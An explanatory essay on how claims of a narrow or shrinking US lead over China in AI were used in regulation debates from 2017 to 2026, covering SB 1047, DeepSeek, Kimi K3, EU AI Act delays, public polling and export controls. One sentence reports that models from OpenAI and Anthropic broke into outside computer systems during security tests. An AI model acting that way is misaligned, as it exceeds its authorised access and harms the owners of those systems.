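# Claims of a Narrowing Lead in Debates over AI Regulation

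## The argument from a shrinking lead and what it assumes

When a government considers rules for artificial intelligence, someone usually objects that a rival country or company is close behind and that the rules would let it overtake the leader. In most versions the leader is the United States and the rival is China. David Sacks, a technology investor and former "AI czar" in the Trump administration, made this objection on the Fox Business programme *Kudlow* on 8 June 2026. He said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that overregulation could give China the lead, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

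Remarks like this are gap claims, which are public statements, made to support a policy, that a rival is close behind, catching up or already ahead. Sacks was arguing against more oversight, which here means binding rules and official checks on AI developers, such as testing, disclosure, licensing, liability or approval before release.

The main question that spring was whether AI models should need approval before release. In early May, Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that the White House was studying an order on models that might create security holes. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said these models would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it. Trump was due to sign an order on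 21 May but postponed it. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (O'Brien, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). The delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other industry figures (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

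Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to some frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before other trusted partners receive them. It creates no mandatory licence. Sacks praised the order the same day for ruling out an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). His warning six days later was therefore probably aimed at an approval system that Washington might still adopt, not at the order already in force.

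### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. There is a race: both sides want the same thing, and it matters who is ahead.
2. The leader is ahead by a stated amount.
3. That amount is small, or it is shrinking.
4. The proposed rule would slow the leader more than the follower.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

The conclusion is that the government should not adopt the rule. Speakers rarely state all five premises. Sacks stated the size of the lead and called it small. He assumed there was a race, implied that rules would slow American firms more than Chinese ones, and left the audience to compare the harms. Any one of the five premises can be false even if the other four are true.

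The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line. The space race, by contrast, more or less ended with the Moon landing. They expect AI to be a continuing contest with small rewards for being briefly in front. A person could agree with them and still believe that the United States is nine months ahead and that a licensing law would shorten that lead by three months. The United States and China may also be competing for different things. Analysts at the bank JPMorganChase describe an American bet on frontier capability and a Chinese bet on adoption, scale and the integration of AI into physical systems. If they are right, a lead in frontier capability may be weak evidence of who is winning in the areas China is betting on.

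A stated lead can be wrong, or it can be right about something other than what the listener has in mind. A lead can be measured in months, test scores, computing power or use, and these measures can disagree. In June 2025 Sacks, then still in his White House post, said China was three to six months behind, as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. The White House then explained that he meant AI models, and that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. Chips matter because they supply most of the computing power that developers use to train and run models. That week, people could therefore cite the figure for models or the larger one for chips, depending on how big a lead they wanted to show.

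A similar mistake is easy to make with open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. Readers can mistake this comparison of two kinds of model for a comparison of two countries, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

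### Small is not the same as shrinking

Premise 3 claims both that the lead is small and that it is shrinking. People often run these claims together, but neither implies the other. Sacks's own estimates of the lead were three to six months in June 2025 and six to nine months in June 2026. Both are small, but they don't show a shrinking lead. Taken at face value, they show one that grew by three months in a year, though they are too loose to really establish growth.

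The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* claimed that the American lead was shrinking. It was published in July 2026, after two new Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, had come close to the leading American ones. It said China was "no longer nine months behind" and had "nearly caught up", and contrasted this with the thousands of AI bills then before state legislatures.

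A one-off delay to the leader affects a steady lead differently from a shrinking one. Suppose a rule delays the leader by two months, once, and does not affect the follower. If the lead is a steady eight months, it falls to six and stays there. If the lead starts at eight months but shrinks by half a month every month, the follower draws level after 16 months without the rule and after 12 with it. Refusing the rule would then delay parity by four months but not prevent it. In general, with a lead of L months that shrinks by r months per month, a one-off delay of d months brings parity forward from L/r months to (L − d)/r months.

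A shrinking lead is more alarming than a small one, but it also means a proposed AI rule would be less responsible if the lead were lost. Anyone who opposes the rule because the lead is shrinking should explain what is causing the decline and why blocking the rule would affect that cause.

### Who gets slowed, and what it costs

Premise 4 is about the difference between two delays. If a rule delays the leader by a months and the follower by b months, the lead falls by a − b. An opponent of the argument can say that a is close to zero because the rule is easy to follow. An opponent can also say that b is larger than it looks, because the follower has rules of its own or must meet the leader's rules to sell in the leader's market.

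The follower may also be learning from the leader, which is a less obvious way for b to rise. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which spend extra computation on a problem before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and said little about its method, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. If progress generally spreads like this, slowing the leader slows the follower too, and the two delays partly cancel.

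The same premise supports preemption, a federal law or order that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The complaint here is more about the number of rules than the content of any one. The Washington Examiner's May 2026 editorial *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* argued that a patchwork of regulation by 50 states would hold back AI and "cede leadership to China". A person could accept that and still want a strict federal law, since one national standard would replace the patchwork however demanding it was.

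Premise 5, the comparison of harms, should weigh the value of the months of lead lost to a rule against the reduction in expected harm, which is the fall in the harm's probability multiplied by its size (plus any fall in its severity). The premise is usually put as a choice between losing the lead and suffering the harm, but a rule that takes one month from an eight-month lead leaves seven, and a rule against a danger seldom removes all of it. Someone can therefore grant every other premise, including that the rule slows development, and still favour the rule. Governments already make such judgments. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of prescription drugs, toxic chemicals and cars, where advanced economies weigh technological leadership against the harms of leaving a market unregulated.

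### The same gap as a reason for controls

The conclusion reverses if the proposed measure slows the follower more than the leader and the other premises stay the same: there is a race, the lead is small, and losing it would be very bad. A small lead then becomes a reason for government to act, and the smaller the lead, the stronger the reason.

Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips or chip-making tools abroad, are the standard example of regulation that could protect a lead. Another example is limits on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese firms had run more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A measure that stopped this would protect the lead on the argument's own terms. The June 2026 order includes both lines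 of thought in its opening paragraphs, crediting American leadership partly to the refusal to burden the industry with regulation and then making it policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that reached the top of coding leaderboards within a day, and commentators drew different conclusions from it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that Sacks took the release as a warning about American regulation and said it showed "how you lose the AI race". The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, questioned the roughly one trillion dollars of American capital spending and wanted Congress to investigate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science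 adviser, alleged that Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary that opposed restrictions on Chinese models in the United States, discussed this allegation.

They were all looking at the same model, but they disagreed about what had let China come so close, and therefore about what would help. Knowing the size of the gap doesn't answer either question.

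### Abiri's three assumptions

The fullest academic treatment of the argument is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. Abiri calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and describes it as the belief that a country gains more security by moving a month faster than by reducing risk through early oversight, so states should postpone rules until their lead is secure. He says this makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and he argues that all three are false.

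The Durable Lead assumption is that a country can turn a temporary burst of speed into a lead that rivals cannot quickly close or leapfrog. Its defenders point to the billions that a frontier data centre costs, export controls on chips, and the difficulty customers have in leaving a platform they have built on. The Low Drag assumption is that licensing, mandatory testing and disclosure cause enough delay that removing them yields a real gain in speed. (The name is a little confusing, since the assumption is that rules create a lot of drag.) The Net Security Benefit assumption is that the security advantages of reaching the frontier first outweigh the vulnerabilities that fast, lightly governed deployment creates.

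Low Drag is close to premise 4, but it concerns only whether rules slow development, while premise 4 concerns whether they slow the leader more than the follower. Net Security Benefit is a version of premise 5 in which a rule's security benefits are weighed against its security harms. The harm a rule prevents may be a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so this is a useful correction to the usual framing, which sets national security against consumer protection or some other domestic good.

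Durable Lead has no counterpart among the five premises, and it is in tension with premise 3. The argument's urgency comes from a lead so thin that a rule could erase it, yet its stakes depend on a lead lasting once it is won. A person can believe both, but only by holding that something will later make a fragile lead secure. One candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system advanced enough to improve itself keeps pulling further ahead. Arbel and Tokson treat this as the possible case for a durable lead, but they doubt that the returns would grow fast enough to keep competitors from catching up. Anyone who relies on such a change has to explain what it is and why a lead of a few months would last until then.

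Abiri also finds a related pattern in China, where speakers usually see their own country as behind, and the closeness of the race is a reason for hope as well as fear. China's final rules for generative AI, issued in July 2023, dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri therefore describes the Chinese version as narrower than the American one, since it protects the speed of development and leaves political control intact.

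### Races between countries and races between firms

So far "the leader" has mostly meant a country, but the firms that build the models also race each other, and their order changes quickly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson describe the leading labs as changing places on the leaderboards every month.

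A measure can affect the race among American AI developers without much affecting the race between the United States and China, or the reverse. A federal law that binds every American developer equally may leave their order much the same while reducing the country's lead over China. If a single American firm slows down alone, it may lose its place within weeks, but the national lead will barely change as long as its competitors continue. A claim that "we" will fall behind therefore needs to specify who "we" are, since an executive who makes it may be thinking of a rival American company.

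In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google's parent company, Alphabet, all said that they supported a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Deliberately slowing development, whether by one country's firms or by agreement among several parties, is known as pacing. A coordinated slowdown would address the race between firms, since none would fall behind if all of them slowed together. But Trump responded by pointing to the race between countries, saying that the United States had to outpace China because "whoever wins AI wins", as Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*.

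Sacks, by then described in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* as a top Trump adviser on AI, took a third position. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks told the two firms to slow down on their own, without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability should discipline the industry instead of an approval regime. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that overregulation could lose a lead of six to nine months. If the country's lead depends on those two firms, a month's delay shortens it by the same amount whether a regulator or a chief executive orders it. Sacks could answer that a firm can end its own slowdown the day a rival gets close, whereas an agency tends to stay once Congress has created it. That may well be true, but it is an argument about how reversible a delay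 is, and the size of the lead doesn't support it.

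## The argument against AI rules in the United States and Europe, 2017 to 2026

Years before any legislature seriously tried to regulate AI models, American technology executives were warning that China would overtake the United States in AI. They used the warning first against antitrust and privacy bills, and later against AI laws. Several of those bills failed, but in most cases another explanation for the failure is at least as good as the warning's influence.

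### Antitrust and privacy bills

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a security summit that China would catch up in AI by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The dates matched a plan the Chinese government had published that July, so Schmidt was reporting China's goals more than measuring its progress. He wanted Washington to treat AI as a national priority and wasn't opposing a particular rule. In August 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he later chaired.

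The speech is the first entry in the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of similar remarks up to September 2023. AI Now favours tougher regulation of large technology companies, and its researchers chose the entries to show that talk of a race had become a defence against regulation. The timeline is therefore good evidence of who said what, but it shows little about how common or effective the argument was.

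Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was among the first to cite China as a reason to oppose a specific kind of rule. A news photographer captured his notes for a congressional hearing in April 2018. They included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a legislator suggested splitting up Facebook. He also said that requiring consent for facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in 2019 that nobody was going to break up China's technology companies.

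By 2021 the industry had worked these passing remarks into a detailed case against a group of antitrust bills in Congress. An essay that the AI Now Institute published with the timeline discusses a white paper from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook. One bill would have restricted mergers by large American platforms but not by their foreign rivals. Another would have made the platforms share data and work with other companies' services, including foreign ones. The lobbyists explained how a rule could slow the leader more than the follower, which most later speakers have not done, but they didn't say how far ahead the United States was.

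Twelve former security officials repeated the argument in a public letter that September. Politico soon reported that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by the big technology companies. None of the bills became law. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act got furthest. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, four months after the letter and with support from both parties, but never reached the Senate floor. Its opponents had also said that it would break popular services such as Amazon Prime and make it harder to moderate content, and the record doesn't show that fear of China mattered more than these complaints.

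In September 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce said that the proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act could make American companies less competitive during a global AI race with China. A House committee had already approved the bill by 53 votes to 2. It stalled after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it would override stronger protections in California. This dispute over federal and state law seems to have stopped the bill, rather than the claim about competition with China.

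AI Now also questions how these claims portray China. Chinese regulators were fining Alibaba and Tencent at the time, and China was building a body of data protection law while the United States still had no general federal privacy statute. Laws can go unenforced, so this doesn't prove that Chinese firms faced equal burdens, but anyone who claims that rules would slow only American firms has to consider China's rules too. The Biden administration rejected the antitrust version of the argument in a July 2021 executive order, in which it argued that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

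The argument moved to AI models themselves after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The following month Senator Mike Rounds and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, said that a pause would help China. China was requiring its models to reflect socialist principles, and Sankar was concerned partly because he thought those constraints could become the world's standard. Congress was not considering a bill to impose a pause, so their argument could not have defeated one.

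### California's SB 1047

The first major American fight over a law on frontier models came in California in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued developers over catastrophic harm.

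OpenAI opposed the bill in August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that federal rules were the right way to protect "America's AI edge". He didn't estimate how big that edge was or how much the bill would reduce it. Anthropic would have been subject to the same duties, but it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

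Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it selected models by cost and size instead of by how people used them, so it could burden harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous uses of small ones. He also worried about holding back innovation, but he didn't base the veto on China. A year later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the American lead look much smaller, he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 is a lighter law, but a governor who was mainly worried about China would have had more reason to refuse in 2025 than in 2024.

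### DeepSeek and the attempt to block state laws

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he added that cheaper AI could be a good thing. For the first time, people who claimed that the American lead was narrowing could point to a Chinese product that much of the public had heard of.

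DeepSeek's R1 didn't cause the Trump administration's turn against AI regulation. During the 2024 campaign, Trump's party had promised to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had made some developers report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it the day DeepSeek released R1. Three days later, still before the market reacted to the model, he ordered officials to look for other policies that might hold AI back.

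Vice President JD Vance took the new policy to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned European governments that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Vance mostly described an America that was ahead and meant to stay there, though his speech is often grouped with gap claims. He came closer to a gap claim in a later remark, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, when he worried that an American pause for safety could leave people "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

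OpenAI made the claim directly in March, in its submission to the White House for a planned national AI strategy. It wrote that the US lead "is not wide and is narrowing" and cited DeepSeek as evidence. It asked for a federal framework that would be voluntary for developers and override state laws, noting that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. It also asked for permission to train on copyrighted material, warning that the race would effectively be over if only Chinese developers had free access to data.

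R1 was reasonable evidence that the lead was smaller than many Americans had thought, but much weaker evidence for the policies OpenAI wanted. Few of the 781 bills had become law, and none had slowed OpenAI while DeepSeek was catching up. *Winning the Race*, the strategy the White House published in July, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some kinds of funding. This gave OpenAI part of what it wanted, but the administration had chosen its direction in January, and OpenAI was one of thousands of organisations and individuals that sent comments.

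The same argument had its clearest test in Congress that summer. In May the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters of the ban often cited competition with China. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the ban "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down. Advertisements for the ban said China must not get the upper hand. Before a hearing that month, Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, had said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to copy European regulation. At the hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was hard to know how far ahead American models were, but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time".

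On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed hours earlier and supporters of the ban, including Cruz, joined the majority once the ban was going to lose. Even so, its supporters had failed to hold a majority in a Senate that their own side controlled. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to strike the ban, didn't deny that there was a race, but said Congress couldn't stop states from protecting children, artists and consumers until it had passed federal protections of its own. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general also objected to losing their powers.

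Congressional leaders tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept those laws. The order described the United States as racing adversaries for supremacy in AI, but gave no estimate of its lead.

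The order split Trump's supporters. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sacks wanted a "single federal or national framework", while Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, had lobbied at Mar-a-Lago against Sacks's policies. Bannon wanted the laboratories to pause their pursuit of superintelligence until people understood the risks better, and complained that opening a nail salon in Washington involved ten times more regulation than their work did. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on frontier model safety later that month.

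### Kimi K3

By June 2026 the White House opposed AI regulation in principle but intervened case by case, an approach that Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called a "shadow AI policy". One dispute was over whether to restrict access to the most advanced American models on national security grounds. Sacks said restrictions could undercut the previous summer's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). People in Washington were thus already arguing about how to respond to a close race when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July.

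Pressure for oversight was growing too. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed industry-funded standards for frontier AI under federal supervision. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) described the break-ins and K3 as shocks that together turned theoretical proposals into an urgent policy fight.

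Sacks responded to K3 the day after its release. He wrote that a Chinese model had taken first place for the first time on the Frontend Code Arena, a site that ranks AI models, and that K3 was at or near the frontier on other tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported his complaint that America was "tying itself in knots" over AI, for example with bans on new data centres. This was better evidence than Schmidt had offered in 2017, since it at least concerned a model that people could try, but it was very early. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had cautioned that K3 had been available for only hours, and that first benchmarks and popular demonstrations might overstate its reliability.

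The ranking also did not show what had held American developers back. A local ban on a data centre could eventually slow them, but it would hardly explain the quality of models they had already trained. Over the following weekend, Sacks also blamed the developers' own safeguards. "Woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness," he wrote. Fortune (2026) reported the post along with his criticism of Anthropic. Dean Ball of OpenAI disputed his analysis. By this point, Sacks was using the claim of a narrowing lead against limits companies had set for themselves, which repealing a law would not remove.

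Others in Washington drew more mixed conclusions. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote on 22 July that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Estimates in late 2022 had put it at three years or more. Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had just released one of the models in question. He listed three unsettled questions: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Only the first is about oversight of American developers. On the second, much of the industry opposed a ban. According to Fortune (2026), Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that "having more models is a good thing", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared an open letter defending open weights, whose signatories included Meta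 and Microsoft.

By 25 July, barely a week after his warning, Sacks was saying that the panic over Kimi should stop. He said that American models were still ahead, and further ahead if unreleased models were counted. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reported that he cited a joint American and British government evaluation in which K3 trailed the best American models at cyberattack tasks. He also cited the rapid revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. He concluded that Trump's light regulatory approach was working and that the United States would keep winning as long as it didn't sabotage itself with unnecessary rules.

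The two positions are consistent, since a small lead might make rules dangerous and a large one might show that light regulation had succeeded. But the recommendation was the same whether China seemed about to win or well behind, so new evidence about the size of the lead apparently couldn't have changed it. Someone who wanted more oversight could also use either finding as support, saying that a large lead leaves room to be careful and a small one proves that deregulation has failed.

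The release of K3 also does not appear to have defeated any rule. The voluntary testing order from June stayed in place, and Congress was no further from passing a licensing law after the release than before it.

### September 2026 and the bills in Congress

On 13 September, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him about the executives' call for a slowdown. He said that he wanted to stay ahead of China and accepted that some guardrails might be needed, but named none, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" and suggested, without explaining how, that winning would itself help with the risks.

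Republican leaders in Congress also treated the race with China as a reason to limit AI rules, but they were more open to legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge over China would be a national security threat. Cruz said that he would "rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots" (Phillips, 2026, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*). He was also working on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks.

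Trump went further at the United Nations on 22 September, where he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He still said that whoever mastered the technology first would win, but he now also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he regards as a hoax (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). If the danger isn't real, a rule against it is a bad idea however far behind China is. He also objected to international control as such, and said that the Justice Department would watch AI closely (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

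António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked earlier that day for leading AI countries to share information about emerging risks and for a common framework to manage them. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman were also heading to the UN to ask for oversight. They head two of the firms whose lead Trump wanted to protect, and he had refused oversight on their country's behalf.

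The evidence that the gap claim mattered is stronger here than in most earlier episodes, because Trump, who made the decision, gave it as his reason. He had also cited it in May, when he postponed the order on model testing. But it was one reason among several, and he had opposed AI rules since before DeepSeek. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also described a divided Congress that was unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident, which would have been an obstacle even with a willing president.

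Members of Congress kept writing bills anyway. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed pausing advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to oversee it. In early December, the newsletter Transformer counted three other major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement that Sacks has opposed all year. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of these bills would override stronger state laws, unlike the measure to block such laws that the House passed in 2025.

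### Europe's version

Europe doesn't lead in frontier models, so its politicians can't easily warn about losing the lead. They say instead that Europe is behind and that its rules will stop it from catching up. This reverses the fourth premise of the American argument, because the European version requires that a rule slow the follower more than the leader.

It is hard to show that the EU's AI Act puts European firms at a disadvantage, because the Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, including OpenAI and Google. A small company may find the paperwork harder to afford than a large one does, and a European start-up depends more on the European market. Both points support lighter duties for small firms, but not obviously for all firms.

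In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Siemens and Renault, argued in an open letter that Parliament's draft of the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. That November the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. They proposed that companies write their own codes of conduct, initially without penalties. Two promising developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules, and politicians in both countries hoped that the firms would become national champions.

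The three governments had wanted self-regulation, but in December 2023 negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, with exemptions for many open-source ones. The most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used in training, also need safety evaluations and incident reports. This spared smaller developers the heaviest duties. Fear of falling further behind may partly explain the exemptions and lighter duties, but open-source groups had asked for exemptions for their own reasons, and a rule about dangerous capabilities would naturally start with the largest models.

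French President Emmanuel Macron attacked the deal within days. He said that Europe risked regulating "things that we will no longer produce or invent", and that France and Britain were both "very far behind the Chinese and the Americans". As evidence, he said that Britain had no such rules for foundation models. Europe's rules hadn't taken effect yet either, so they couldn't have caused the gap he described, although he could reasonably fear that they would widen it.

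The argument had more effect once the Act was law. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause, but the Commission refused. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on European competitiveness was widely cited in Brussels, called for a delay to the next stage of the Act. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, such as machinery, the deadline would be August 2028.

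The Commission justified the proposal partly on grounds of competitiveness and included it in a wider package meant to cut costs for business. But it also said that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, which would have been a reason for delay even if Europe had been far ahead. The postponement also had little to do with the gap Macron was worried about. It mainly covered companies that build or use AI for sensitive purposes, while the main duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

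### Does the argument persuade people?

Politicians and lobbyists address the claim of a narrowing lead to officials, but they usually describe it as something the public should care about. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, tested the claim's effect on the public in an experiment within a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults. They published it in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019).

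All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned some of them to read a short news article as well. One version said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. A second warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third added an appeal to humanity's common interests. Respondents then rated the statement that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. They also rated the statement that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant losing some American advantages.

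Respondents weakly agreed with both statements, and the articles did little to change their views. Their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated, so many apparently didn't see competing and cooperating as alternatives. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it took place more than four years before ChatGPT and concerned military investment, not domestic safety rules. Everyone, including the control group, had also read about an arms race, so the experiment can show that an extra article added little, but not how the idea of a race affects people who haven't heard of it.

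Pollsters later asked more directly about the trade-off between safety and speed. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, while Congress was considering the ban on state laws. It asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer such rules. Overall, 80% chose keeping the rules, 9% chose speed, and the rest were unsure. Among Republicans, 79% chose keeping the rules.

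Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded and chairs. The group regularly warns about Chinese technology, so it had little reason to want this answer. Most respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. They seem to have accepted that there was a race and still preferred the slower option. That position is coherent for anyone who thinks the United States can slow down somewhat and still lead, or that the harm is worse than losing part of the lead.

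The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, got a similar result when it polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5% favoured the fast, lightly regulated development they were told was under way. An advocacy group's wording deserves more suspicion than Gallup's, and "proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with. AP-NORC asked a plainer question in October 2026, weeks after Trump's speech at the UN, and 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. That question didn't mention rules or China, so it measures unease about the pace more than willingness to give something up for safety.

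These results are evidence against the idea that the gap claim has won over the American public, but they are less informative about whether it influences policy. A voter can prefer safety rules and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, while a senator may hear about China from every technology company that visits. The polls also leave out the figures the argument depends on. Gallup asked about developing AI "more slowly", which could mean a delay of a week or five years, and didn't mention that China might pull ahead as a result. Some of the 80% might change their minds if a rule would shorten an eight-month lead by six months, and some of the 9% might if it would shorten the lead by two weeks.

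## The same gap as a case for controls, security rules and coordinated slowing

Many people who believe that China is close behind want more government action. Since early 2025 they have cited the small American lead to argue for limits on chip sales, protection against copying, restrictions on Chinese models and a coordinated slowdown. Each argument depends on a different claim about the gap, so a wider gap would strengthen some and weaken others.

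### Export controls

OpenAI cited DeepSeek's R1 in March 2025 as a reason to override state AI laws. Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, had already cited R1 as a reason to restrict chip sales. In a January 2025 essay, reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he accepted that DeepSeek had come close to the American frontier in some respects, and at lower cost. He concluded that this made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

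Amodei saw DeepSeek's progress as a reason for export controls, even though the controls had apparently failed to keep the company away from the frontier. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a cheap model that roughly matched American ones from seven to ten months earlier was close to the trend. Developers usually spend the savings from better methods on a stronger model, so each chip becomes more valuable and the country with more chips gains more from every new method.

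Amodei expected AI better than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought China might smuggle in tens of thousands of chips but doubted it could smuggle in millions. If the controls held, the United States and its allies would be alone at the frontier for a while, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

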